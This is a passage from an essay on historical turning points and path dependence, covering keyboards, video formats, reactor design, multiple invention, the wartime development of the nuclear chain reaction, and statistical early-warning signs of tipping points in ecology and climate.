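In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory experiment to see whether people would get locked in to inferior products, and found no examples, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But their participants hadn't spent years learning to use one product, so the result applies better to new markets than to old standards.

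### Video recorders and railway tracks

In the history that Liebowitz and Margolis tell, VHS overcame the early lead of Sony's Betamax and had an advantage that buyers could see, a longer recording time. This fits badly with the common view of home video as a second QWERTY, in which VHS beat a superior format through luck. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its engineers had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, which held an hour of tape. The designers of VHS chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for a film. In the summer of 1977 RCA brought out a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

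Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is better evidence that early choices can last. *Path Dependence* notes that new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect with, even when their engineers preferred another. More than half of the world's track uses the gauge that George Stephenson took from coal tramways for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. But Spain, Russia and India built large networks with wider gauges, and these also work well.

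These rail networks resemble the separate worlds of the Music Lab experiment, in which the same songs did better in some worlds than in others. Engineering alone did not dictate one gauge, and each network kept the one it started with. But governments may have had reasons for choosing a gauge, so the differences needn't be due to luck. Foreign keyboards are a less useful comparison because the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ were adapted from the American layout, not chosen independently. This also weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that QWERTY's spread abroad is a sign of its merit.

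### Submarines and power stations

The design of nuclear power stations has far larger consequences than the design of a keyboard. Most of them use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Engineers have also built reactors that slow the neutrons with graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of light water to the US Navy, which paid to develop it because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. By the time electricity companies were ready to order reactors in large numbers, light water had a long head start.

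Cowan later built a model of how such a head start can become permanent. As Liebowitz and Margolis describe it, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is. A cautious buyer has two reasons to choose the design that others have already tried, and a better one may never get enough trials for buyers to learn that it is better. A central planner could avoid this by paying for experiments with several designs, which is why Liebowitz and Margolis class the model as third-degree path dependence.

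It is harder to show that the reactors themselves are such a case. Cowan regarded light water as probably inferior, but the other designs never received comparable investment, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Britain and Canada used other designs, but their experience could support either view of light water. Britain persisted with gas-cooled graphite reactors, but the second generation suffered long delays, and the country eventually built a light-water reactor as well. Canada has run heavy-water reactors successfully for decades.

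It is also unclear whether the outcome depended on submarines. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States had already built large enrichment plants to make atomic bombs. Those plants would have favoured light water even without the Navy. Soviet engineers also developed their own light-water power reactors, though they too were designing reactors for submarines.

The Navy's programme was also a large, deliberate effort. It was an accident only in David's sense, because the Navy's reasons had little to do with cheap electricity. The Navy's choice of coolant was a smaller event, but it seems to have chosen water on its merits as a coolant for submarines. It tried water in its first nuclear submarine and liquid sodium in its second, then replaced the sodium reactor with a water-cooled one after technical problems.

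### Inventions that several people made

These disputes are about which version of a technology won. There is much stronger evidence against the idea that accident decided whether the technology appeared at all. David himself calls Sholes "the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter". In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The best-known example is the telephone. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for one and Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a formal notice that he was working on a similar invention.

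The sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that duplication is the normal pattern in science. A discovery may look unique only because others who were close to making it stopped when they heard the news, so lists of duplicate discoveries may be too short.

Such lists are also biased in the other direction. Their compilers looked for duplicates, much as AI Impacts looked for trends that had jumped, and did not count inventions that only one person made. They also had to decide when two inventions are the same. Fifty-two typewriters are a case of multiple invention if any writing machine counts, but perhaps not if the machines must share a mechanism.

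Even an accurate count of duplicates would not show that inventions are inevitable. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are possible in some decade, and that the number of independent inventors for each follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one. Then about 264 inventions will have two or more inventors, but 368 will have just one, and another 368 will have none and won't appear that decade. With an average of three inventors each, only about 50 would fail to appear.

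| Average number of inventors | Share of possible inventions that nobody makes | Share of actual inventions with two or more inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

So we need to know what share of inventions had several inventors, and we can't get that from a list of 148 successes. To estimate it, we need a record of work in progress that includes the people who came second. Structural biology has something close to this. Researchers deposit protein structures in a public archive, often before they publish, and in *Scooped!* (2025) the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the archive to find teams that had been racing to solve the same structure. The losing teams got less attention, but most of them still published, so without the winner the result would usually have come only a little later. But protein structures are well-defined targets that many laboratories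 know how to pursue, so duplication is probably rarer where nobody has yet seen that there is a problem to solve.

### Testing a counterfactual

A claim about what would have happened without a given accident is much better if it starts from a small change. We can reasonably ask what would have happened if McGurrin had learned to type on a Caligraph, because he could easily have done so while everything else in 1888 stayed the same. To imagine the typewriter without Remington, we have to remove a factory, its mechanics and its capital all at once, so whatever followed would not show that a small cause can have a large effect.

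The historian then has to trace how the change would have spread. For McGurrin's victory to matter, typists had to hear of it, schools had to respond by teaching QWERTY, offices had to buy the machines that graduates could use, and rival manufacturers had to convert. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, there is a 41 per cent chance that all four happen. The first step already looks weak, because newspaper readers also learned about fast typists who used the Caligraph.

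David also requires that several paths were open at the time, and that each was stable enough that people who took it would not soon have switched to the same technology as everyone else. Railway gauge met this requirement, but home video apparently did not, since buyers left Betamax as soon as they could record for longer on another format.

The last check is whether another person or cause would have led to the same result. If Bell had fallen ill in February 1876, Gray would still have had a telephone, although the patent and the fortune that came with it might have gone to someone else. Similarly, the enrichment plants would still have favoured light-water reactors if the Navy had never wanted submarines.

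What counts as a substitute depends on how narrowly we describe the outcome. Without Sholes, somebody else would very probably have sold a practical typewriter within a few years, because many people had already tried. Offices and typists would still have needed a common layout and would probably have settled on one eventually. But it would almost certainly not have been QWERTY, because its letter order came from the way Sholes hung his typebars.

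## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945: a turning point argued for in advance

In the mid-1930s, about a decade before anyone exploded an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard warned the British government that a nuclear chain reaction might produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Economists, by contrast, began arguing about the typewriter about a century after the market had settled on a keyboard. Because the people involved in the nuclear work left dated letters, calculations and measurements at almost every step, we can ask what the evidence supported at each date, and which of the four conditions for a dam-burst it had shown: stored potential, a barrier, a release that feeds itself, and difficulty of return.

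### A patent on an unknown reaction

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei held a great deal of energy, but they could get at it only in the tiny amounts that radioactive atoms give off. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed controlled nuclear power as "moonshine", according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. He was right about the methods then available.

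Szilard, a Hungarian who had just fled from Germany to England, thought of a method nobody had tried. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and Weart notes that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind.

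In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, why so few people took Szilard seriously. Wellerstein answered that Szilard's patent described what would follow if a reaction triggered by one neutron released more than one, but nobody had observed such a reaction. Szilard wanted to begin his search for one with iridium, about 15 places from uranium in the periodic table, and some of his schemes relied on particles made of two neutrons, which are not stable.

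A reasonable observer in 1934 should have accepted the conditional claim but thought its premise improbable. Experiments had shown the stored potential but none of the other conditions. Still, Szilard's plan to fire neutrons at many elements was cheap enough that even a small chance of so large an effect would have justified funding it.

The missing phenomenon was the splitting of uranium nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been doing this since 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up. She offered no proof, and her paper had little influence.

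### Counting neutrons

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yielded barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. The discovery of this process, fission, made a chain reaction much easier to think of. Ord counts only two people who had thought of one in the previous six years, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After the news of fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it within about a week of each other.

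Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission released. If the average was below one, k would be below 1 in any arrangement of uranium. If it was higher, k might exceed 1, depending on how many neutrons escaped or were absorbed without causing another fission. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University in New York, thought there would probably be too few. He replied "Nuts!" when Szilard, who was now also in New York, asked him to keep the work secret.

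Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and preparing for it. They could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about what to do, because an unnecessary precaution would have done far less harm than a German bomb that nobody had prepared for.

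By mid-March 1939, Joliot's group and two groups at Columbia had all detected neutrons from fission. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. In April, Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four. The true value is about 2.5.

These measurements removed the simplest reason to expect the claim to be false, but they did not prove it. Physicists now knew that a single neutron could split a nucleus and release stored energy, but nobody had shown that enough neutrons would reach and split other nuclei to keep the reaction going. An observer in April 1939 should have regarded a chain reaction as a serious possibility and a bomb as a much more doubtful one.

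### The attempt at secrecy

Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February, explaining that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to accept a majority vote for delay, although he believed scientific morality required publication. The *Physical Review*, which printed most important American physics papers, held back the Columbia results. Physicists in Britain expected their journals to cooperate, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its own papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's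 collaborators, cabled Paris to ask the French to join.

Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American press release in February had already announced the discovery. He was mistaken, since the Washington group had seen only the neutrons that fission fragments emit some seconds later, which are too few to sustain a bomb. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot decided to publish anyway.

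In Weart's view, Szilard and his friends came "within an inch of success". The misleading press release may not have started the nuclear arms race, because the French had several other reasons to refuse and might well have done so even if the release had been correct. Joliot believed in open science, the group needed published results to raise money for nuclear power, and none of them expected every laboratory to keep an unprecedented promise. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of German hands.

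The French paper had quick effects. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and started experiments on uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. But two chemists in Berlin had already discovered fission, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves, so withholding the paper would probably have delayed official interest in Germany by months at most.

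### Good reasons to expect no explosion

In 1939, Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French team all doubted that anyone would build an atomic bomb for many years. Weart thinks they were entirely right about the bomb that people then imagined, which was several tons of natural uranium.

In 1940 *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—it Can't Happen", a one-page article by J. Harrington about the fear that uranium samples in a laboratory might blow up New York. Harrington described a French experiment in which a large mass of uranium under water produced some further fissions, but each generation was smaller than the last and the reaction died out. The French warned that this result might apply only to their own set-up. Harrington added that most scientists thought it very likely applied in general.

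Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, discusses the article in a commentary also called *Don't Worry*. He points out that a negative result under one set of conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to others. Physicists could change them, for example by slowing the neutrons with a better material than water or by using a form of uranium that fast neutrons split easily.

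Harrington reported the evidence accurately, and a reader in 1940 who trusted the article would have correctly concluded that no laboratory sample was going to explode. But the article wrongly treated k as a property of uranium alone, when it also depends on how pure the uranium is, how much of it there is and what it is mixed with.

### A bomb of one kilogram

Two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the argument that changed British policy. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) accepted most of what the sceptics had said, including that a block of ordinary uranium would not sustain a chain reaction and that adding water would almost certainly not help. They also explained why a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fail. Each generation of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, and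 in that time the heated uranium would expand far enough to let the neutrons escape, so the explosion would be of the same order as that of an ordinary high explosive.

Their alternative was to purify the uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many of the neutrons. In almost pure uranium-235 the neutrons would not need slowing down, and each would cause another fission within about 2.6 billionths of a second. If the number of neutrons doubled each time, there would be as many neutrons as atoms in a kilogram of uranium after about 81 doublings, or a fifth of a millionth of a second.

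The amount of uranium matters because neutrons escape through the surface of a sphere while fission produces them throughout its volume. A larger sphere loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the amount at which gains and losses balance, so that k = 1. Frisch and Peierls calculated it as follows:

1. A neutron travels an average distance λ = 1/(nσ) before it causes a fission, where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents. They assumed σ = 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gives λ = 2.6 centimetres.
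2. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, the critical radius is 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimetres.
3. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram, made in two parts that springs would pull together. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite.

The estimate of the critical mass was far too low. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to an overestimate of the cross-section. At a given density, the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so assuming a cross-section twice the true one makes the calculated mass eight times too small. A radius about four times too small was enough to make the mass 77 times too small.

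This greatly affected how long a bomb would take to make. Frisch and Peierls thought that a plant with 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. At that rate, 46 kilograms would take 15 months. They were also too optimistic about the tubes, since according to Ord this method could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade.

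Reed nevertheless judged the analysis fundamentally sound in his earlier *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). The main conclusion required only a critical mass that an industrial country could produce, and 46 kilograms was just within reach, even though it was about 77 times the estimate of 600 grams. If the true value had been another 77 times higher, about 3.5 tonnes, the same reasoning would have led to a bomb that nobody could have built during the war.

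Frisch and Peierls also said where they might be wrong. They wrote that the only uncertainty was the critical size, which rested on unconfirmed theory, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the matter. They asked the government to pay for at least that step. They suggested checking whether Germany was working on the same idea by looking into uranium mining in Czechoslovakia and the whereabouts of the Munich chemist who had invented the separation method.

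Their department head passed the memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air warfare, and Tizard asked Thomson to form a committee. Szilard had approached the British authorities five years earlier and got no such response. By 1940 physicists knew of a reaction that released more neutrons than it used, and Frisch and Peierls could give an official a weight, a method of production and a first experiment. But Britain was also at war, and Thomson had been working on uranium for a year, so we can't credit the change entirely to a better argument. The error may also have helped, because a bomb that needed 46 kilograms would have looked much less practical.

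An observer who read the memorandum in March 1940 should have thought a uranium-235 bomb was probably possible, but been very unsure whether anyone could make one before the war ended. Frisch and Peierls had identified the barrier: uranium-235 is diluted in about 140 times as much uranium-238. They had only calculated the self-feeding release, and nobody had yet observed one. They also gave a reason to expect that the change would be hard to reverse. No shelter would protect a population, so the most effective reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use another, and each country with a bomb would give its enemies a reason to want one.

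### Fifty-seven layers of graphite

Fermi's group in Chicago was the first to observe a self-sustaining chain reaction, using a different design. They embedded lumps of natural uranium in graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 than to be absorbed by uranium-238. When the group began measuring k in July 1941, nobody knew whether it could exceed 1, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982).

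The physicists stacked the graphite in layers about four inches thick in a squash court under the university's stadium. Uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies them by roughly 1/(1 − k), so the neutron count at the centre rose as the pile grew. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R, by this count, A. The result, R²/A, fell towards zero, which it would reach at k = 1, where the count would become infinite. It would have stayed constant if the materials had been only just good enough to reach k = 1 in an infinitely large pile.

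| Layers | Neutron count at the centre, A | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49. Lines through each later pair of values reach zero at layers 52, 54 and 56, so the prediction improved as the pile approached the tipping point. Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the group added one more layer.

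Earlier tests on smaller piles could not have determined the layer so exactly. Fermi concluded that these tests had underestimated k for the materials by 0.003 or 0.004, about six times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. His group had allowed for such errors by planning a larger sphere and surrounding the pile with a cloth tent, so that they could pump out the air if k turned out too low. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required.

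On 2 December 1942, the physicists withdrew the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, in steps. After each of the earlier steps, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi announced that the next step would make it keep climbing, and it did. The group let the power reach about half a watt before inserting the safety rods.

The neutron count doubled about once a minute. If each generation had taken a thousandth of a second, it would have doubled in about a second. The reaction was slower because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come from fission fragments that release them seconds later. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died out, so the delay limited how fast the reaction could grow.

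The reaction therefore has a second threshold, at a k of about 1.0065, where the immediate neutrons can sustain it by themselves. At k = 1.01, with the same thousandth of a second per generation, the count would have doubled about five times a second. At k = 1.0006, even a careless operator would have had minutes to react, and any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. This weighs against the scenario in Yudkowsky's *Cascades Cycles Insight*, which imagines disaster in Chicago if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. A commenter on the essay added that Fermi had a tested model that predicted where the change would come, which is quite different from a general warning that surprises happen.

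After that afternoon nobody could reasonably doubt that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself. A fast reaction in a bomb was still a prediction until the first test on 16 July 1945. The pile made that prediction more credible and pointed to a second route to a bomb, because reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can separate much more easily than uranium-235. Before the pile ran, the US Army had already acquired land and committed millions of dollars. Waiting for proof would have delayed the project, and the people in charge feared that Germany was ahead.

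### What could have gone differently

The physics was the same for everyone, and all five major powers that Ord examines had a nuclear programme during the war. Once scientists understood fission, some country would very probably have built a bomb eventually, but the date was much less certain. If Fermi's team had recognised fission in 1934, governments would have had five years before the war to work on it. That missed discovery is a good candidate for a pivotal moment, since the change is small and Fermi already had the uranium and the neutrons. Nobody can say with confidence who would have gained from an earlier start, though Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first.

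The best-known candidate is the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939. It led to a government committee under Lyman Briggs that did very little. Wellerstein told Grace that the timeline would hardly have changed without the letter, because other parts of the government were already interested and would have set up something similar.

Wellerstein places the real turning point in 1941, when Thomson's committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham department head who had forwarded the memorandum, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took over the work and expanded it. According to Ord, the United States spent more than a hundred times as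 much over the next three years as it had over the previous three.

Here a great deal depended on a few people, because the report had to go through one official to reach anyone who could act on it. The British would probably have found another way to reach Bush, but perhaps months later. The first bomb was ready two months after Germany surrendered and one month before Japan did, so a delay of months could have meant that nobody used one in the war. The delay would probably not have changed who built the bomb first, because no other country was spending on anything like the American scale, and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943.

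The German programme is the hardest part to judge. In spring 1940, Fermi's group measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi angrily refused. But George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi not to publish, and the figure stayed secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

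To make a bomb, German engineers would also have had to build large reactors, extract the plutonium and design a weapon that worked with it. According to Ord, the design was a bigger challenge for the American plutonium programme than getting the plutonium. The German government had also never made a commitment comparable to the American one. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how the army drafted many of the physicists in 1939. Historians still disagree about whether the leading German scientists misunderstood the bomb or preferred not to pursue it. In either case, the carbon measurement more plausibly decided whether Germany got a working reactor than whether it got a bomb.

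Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in her study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her findings, with the caveat that nobody had independently checked them. She credits Szilard with several important predictions and thinks his efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation. But those efforts may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. So someone can foresee a turning point years in advance and still have little influence on it.

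The last of the four conditions became clear only after 1945. During the war, Bush, Szilard and Bohr had all foreseen an arms race, and Bush urged the government to accept international control and give up its own bombs. The idea had wide support, even among military men, until relations with the Soviet Union broke down.

### A case chosen for its outcome

People study Szilard because he turned out to be right, so his case has the same selection problem as AI Impacts' list of jumps. If other scientists of the 1930s predicted revolutionary weapons on evidence as thin as his was in 1934 and were wrong, few historians would write about them. The history of the bomb shows what good evidence for an exceptional claim can look like and how long it may take to arrive. We can't use it to estimate how often such claims are true, because we would need to count the failures as well. Szilard's own patent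 contains a few failures, including the schemes with unstable two-neutron particles.

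## Can turning points be recognised before or while they happen?

A fair test of how well people recognise turning points must include moments that seemed important but led to nothing, as well as moments that hardly anyone noticed. The US State Department's archives allow something close to this.

### Two million diplomatic cables

The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present. In 1965 he argued that even this chronicler could not tell which events future historians will find significant, because their judgement will depend on later events. To recognise the significance of the storming of the Bastille on the day it happened, the chronicler would have had to foresee the French Revolution and how it would change ideas about who has the right to rule.

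In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested whether important events can be recognised at the time, using 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these, or 0.09 per cent, for the official documentary record of American foreign policy. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed when it was sent from 22 features, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether the sender had marked it for the president or secretary of state.

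In a sample with equal numbers of cables that historians had chosen and passed over, this score separated the two groups well. In the full collection, the cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to have been chosen than those with the lowest.

The researchers also built a rough version of Danto's chronicler, a computer model that used the text of the cables as well as their labels. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and tested it on 1979, from which the historians had chosen 168 cables.

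| Method, tested on 1979 | Cables flagged as historic | Correct | False alarms | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Computer model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Both methods provided strong evidence, but their results look poor because so few cables were chosen. The score for importance at the time flagged 10 per cent of the chosen cables and 0.23 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 43. The odds that any given cable from 1979 would be chosen were about 1 to 1,900, and multiplying them by 43 gives a flagged cable only a 2 per cent chance. The model's ratio was about 300, which raised the chance to 13.5 per cent.

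Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 were near misses that concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged. If we count those as correct, more than half of its 200 choices were good. The cables it overlooked are a harder problem. One came from a review of a policy against hiring gay people. Its sender had labelled it as administrative and left it unclassified, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of all the chosen cables. Historians later saw it as part of the history of gay rights.

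Counting messages doesn't solve the problem either. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) searched the same kind of records for sudden bursts of messages about a subject. The two largest bursts, on visas and transport, only reflected how diplomats used subject labels. Most of the next largest bursts matched well-known events, but smaller ones did so less often.

The study of the cables is limited because it measures agreement with one group of historians, who couldn't read every cable. Two historians also decided how to weight the 22 features, and a secret message isn't necessarily important. Judging single messages is probably harder than judging whole events. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, including the Iranian Revolution and an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. People may therefore recognise a large event while it is happening but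 fail to identify the small decision it depended on.

### Importance that appears late

Scientists overlook important work in much the same way. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined the citations of 22 million papers to see how unusual such delays are. It found a continuous range, with no clear line between ordinary papers and neglected ones. Many of the papers recognised late became important in a different field from the one they were published in.

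Citations to a paper may rise late because its importance has changed. A method may be of little use until someone invents an instrument or a computer that can exploit it, so earlier readers who overlooked it didn't necessarily judge badly.

Patents show why some delay is unavoidable. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues call a patent important if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. An examiner can compare a patent with earlier ones on the day it is filed, but comparing it with later ones requires waiting years for other inventors to build on it or ignore it. Many new inventions have no influence on later ones, so novelty alone is a weak sign of a turning point.

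### Molecular manufacturing

People also predict revolutions that don't happen. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build almost any object, including more assemblers, by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He imagined one that copied itself every thousand seconds, so k = 2 and a generation lasts about 17 minutes. One assembler would become 69 billion in ten hours. He expected cheap manufacturing, machines that repair living cells and dangerous new weapons, and he urged people to prepare.

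Forty years later, nobody has built such a machine, though researchers have made progress in the same direction. Physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and chemists have since made molecular motors and folded DNA into chosen shapes. But most of the work now called nanotechnology concerns materials, coatings and electronic components.

The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that every living cell already contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Ribosomes are good evidence that molecular assembly is possible in principle, but they work in water and join a small set of building blocks into chains, while Drexler wanted machines that could make stiff,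 diamond-like structures. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing.

Like Szilard in 1934, Drexler described what would follow from a step that nobody had shown to be possible. His doubling calculation was correct, but it didn't show that anyone could build the first assembler. Experiments showed within five years that Szilard's step was possible, but none has yet shown this for Drexler's. Assemblers may still be possible, but anyone who planned in 1986 for them to arrive within a few decades was wrong at least about the timing.

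### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning sign that depends less on anyone's opinion. They start with a system that returns to its normal state after small disturbances, such as a lake that clears again after a storm. If x is the distance from the normal state, the simplest model is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. As a approaches 1, the system recovers more slowly, and at a = 1 it does not recover. This is called critical slowing down, and many systems should show it as they approach a tipping point.

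The system also strays further from its normal state, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Each step multiplies the variance V by a² and adds the variance of the new noise, s². When V stops changing, V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²).

| a | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
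| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Researchers can estimate *a* from the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. They calculate it over a window of time, then move the window forward and see whether the correlation rises. Most studies do the same with the variance.

Either figure can mislead. If the noise variance doubles while a stays at 0.5, the total variance rises as much as if a had increased to 0.79. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that variance sometimes does not rise before a transition, and that some sudden transitions may give no warning.

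The method also needs a lot of data. If the true value of a is 0.9, an estimate from 100 measurements will typically fall between about 0.81 and 0.99. A disturbance halves in just over three steps when a is 0.81, but takes 69 steps to halve when a is 0.99.

### Systems chosen because they collapsed

Researchers often test these warning signs on collapses they already know about. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), for instance, describes an analysis of Pacific sediments that gave an excellent "prediction" of the end of the Earth's warm greenhouse period about 34 million years ago.

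*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares searching past records for sudden shifts with a mistake in a Californian criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description was less than 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted a man who matched it. But in a population of millions, several innocent people may match, and the police had found this man by looking for a match. Similarly, a researcher who searches a long climate record for sudden shifts will find some that happened by chance.

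Boettiger and Hastings repeatedly simulated an animal population that tends to stay near 500 but dies out if it falls much below 250. They kept the birth and death rates fixed, so the population never came closer to a tipping point, but it still collapsed by chance in 266 of the simulations. (The paper gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.) Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise much more than in a random sample of the simulations.

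This happened because a population that drifts from 500 to 250 by chance must suffer many losses in quick succession. Successive measurements during that fall resemble each other and lie far from normal, which raises both figures. An observer who saw this pattern before the collapse should still have expected a recovery, because the pull back towards 500 was as strong as ever. The pattern was therefore not a true warning, even though these populations did collapse, a point Boettiger and Hastings repeated in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013).

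Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point worked better and gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that this method may not always avoid them. The reliable solution is to repeat an experiment many times, as in Music Lab, and include the runs that don't collapse, but nobody can do this with the Earth's climate.

The objection would matter less if most systems had tipping points. But *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large survey of field data in which sharp responses to small changes were rarely detectable. It also notes that many ecosystems may change gradually because they can adapt, and that long, high-quality series of measurements are rare.

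### Dating a collapse in the Atlantic

The most contested use of these methods concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In many models it has two stable states, and enough fresh water in the North Atlantic can shut it down. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates a date for the collapse from the rise in variance and autocorrelation in sea-surface temperatures since 1870. It concludes that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued as expected, with a 95 per cent range from 2025 to 2095. The paper also notes that the UN's climate panel considers a full collapse this century unlikely.

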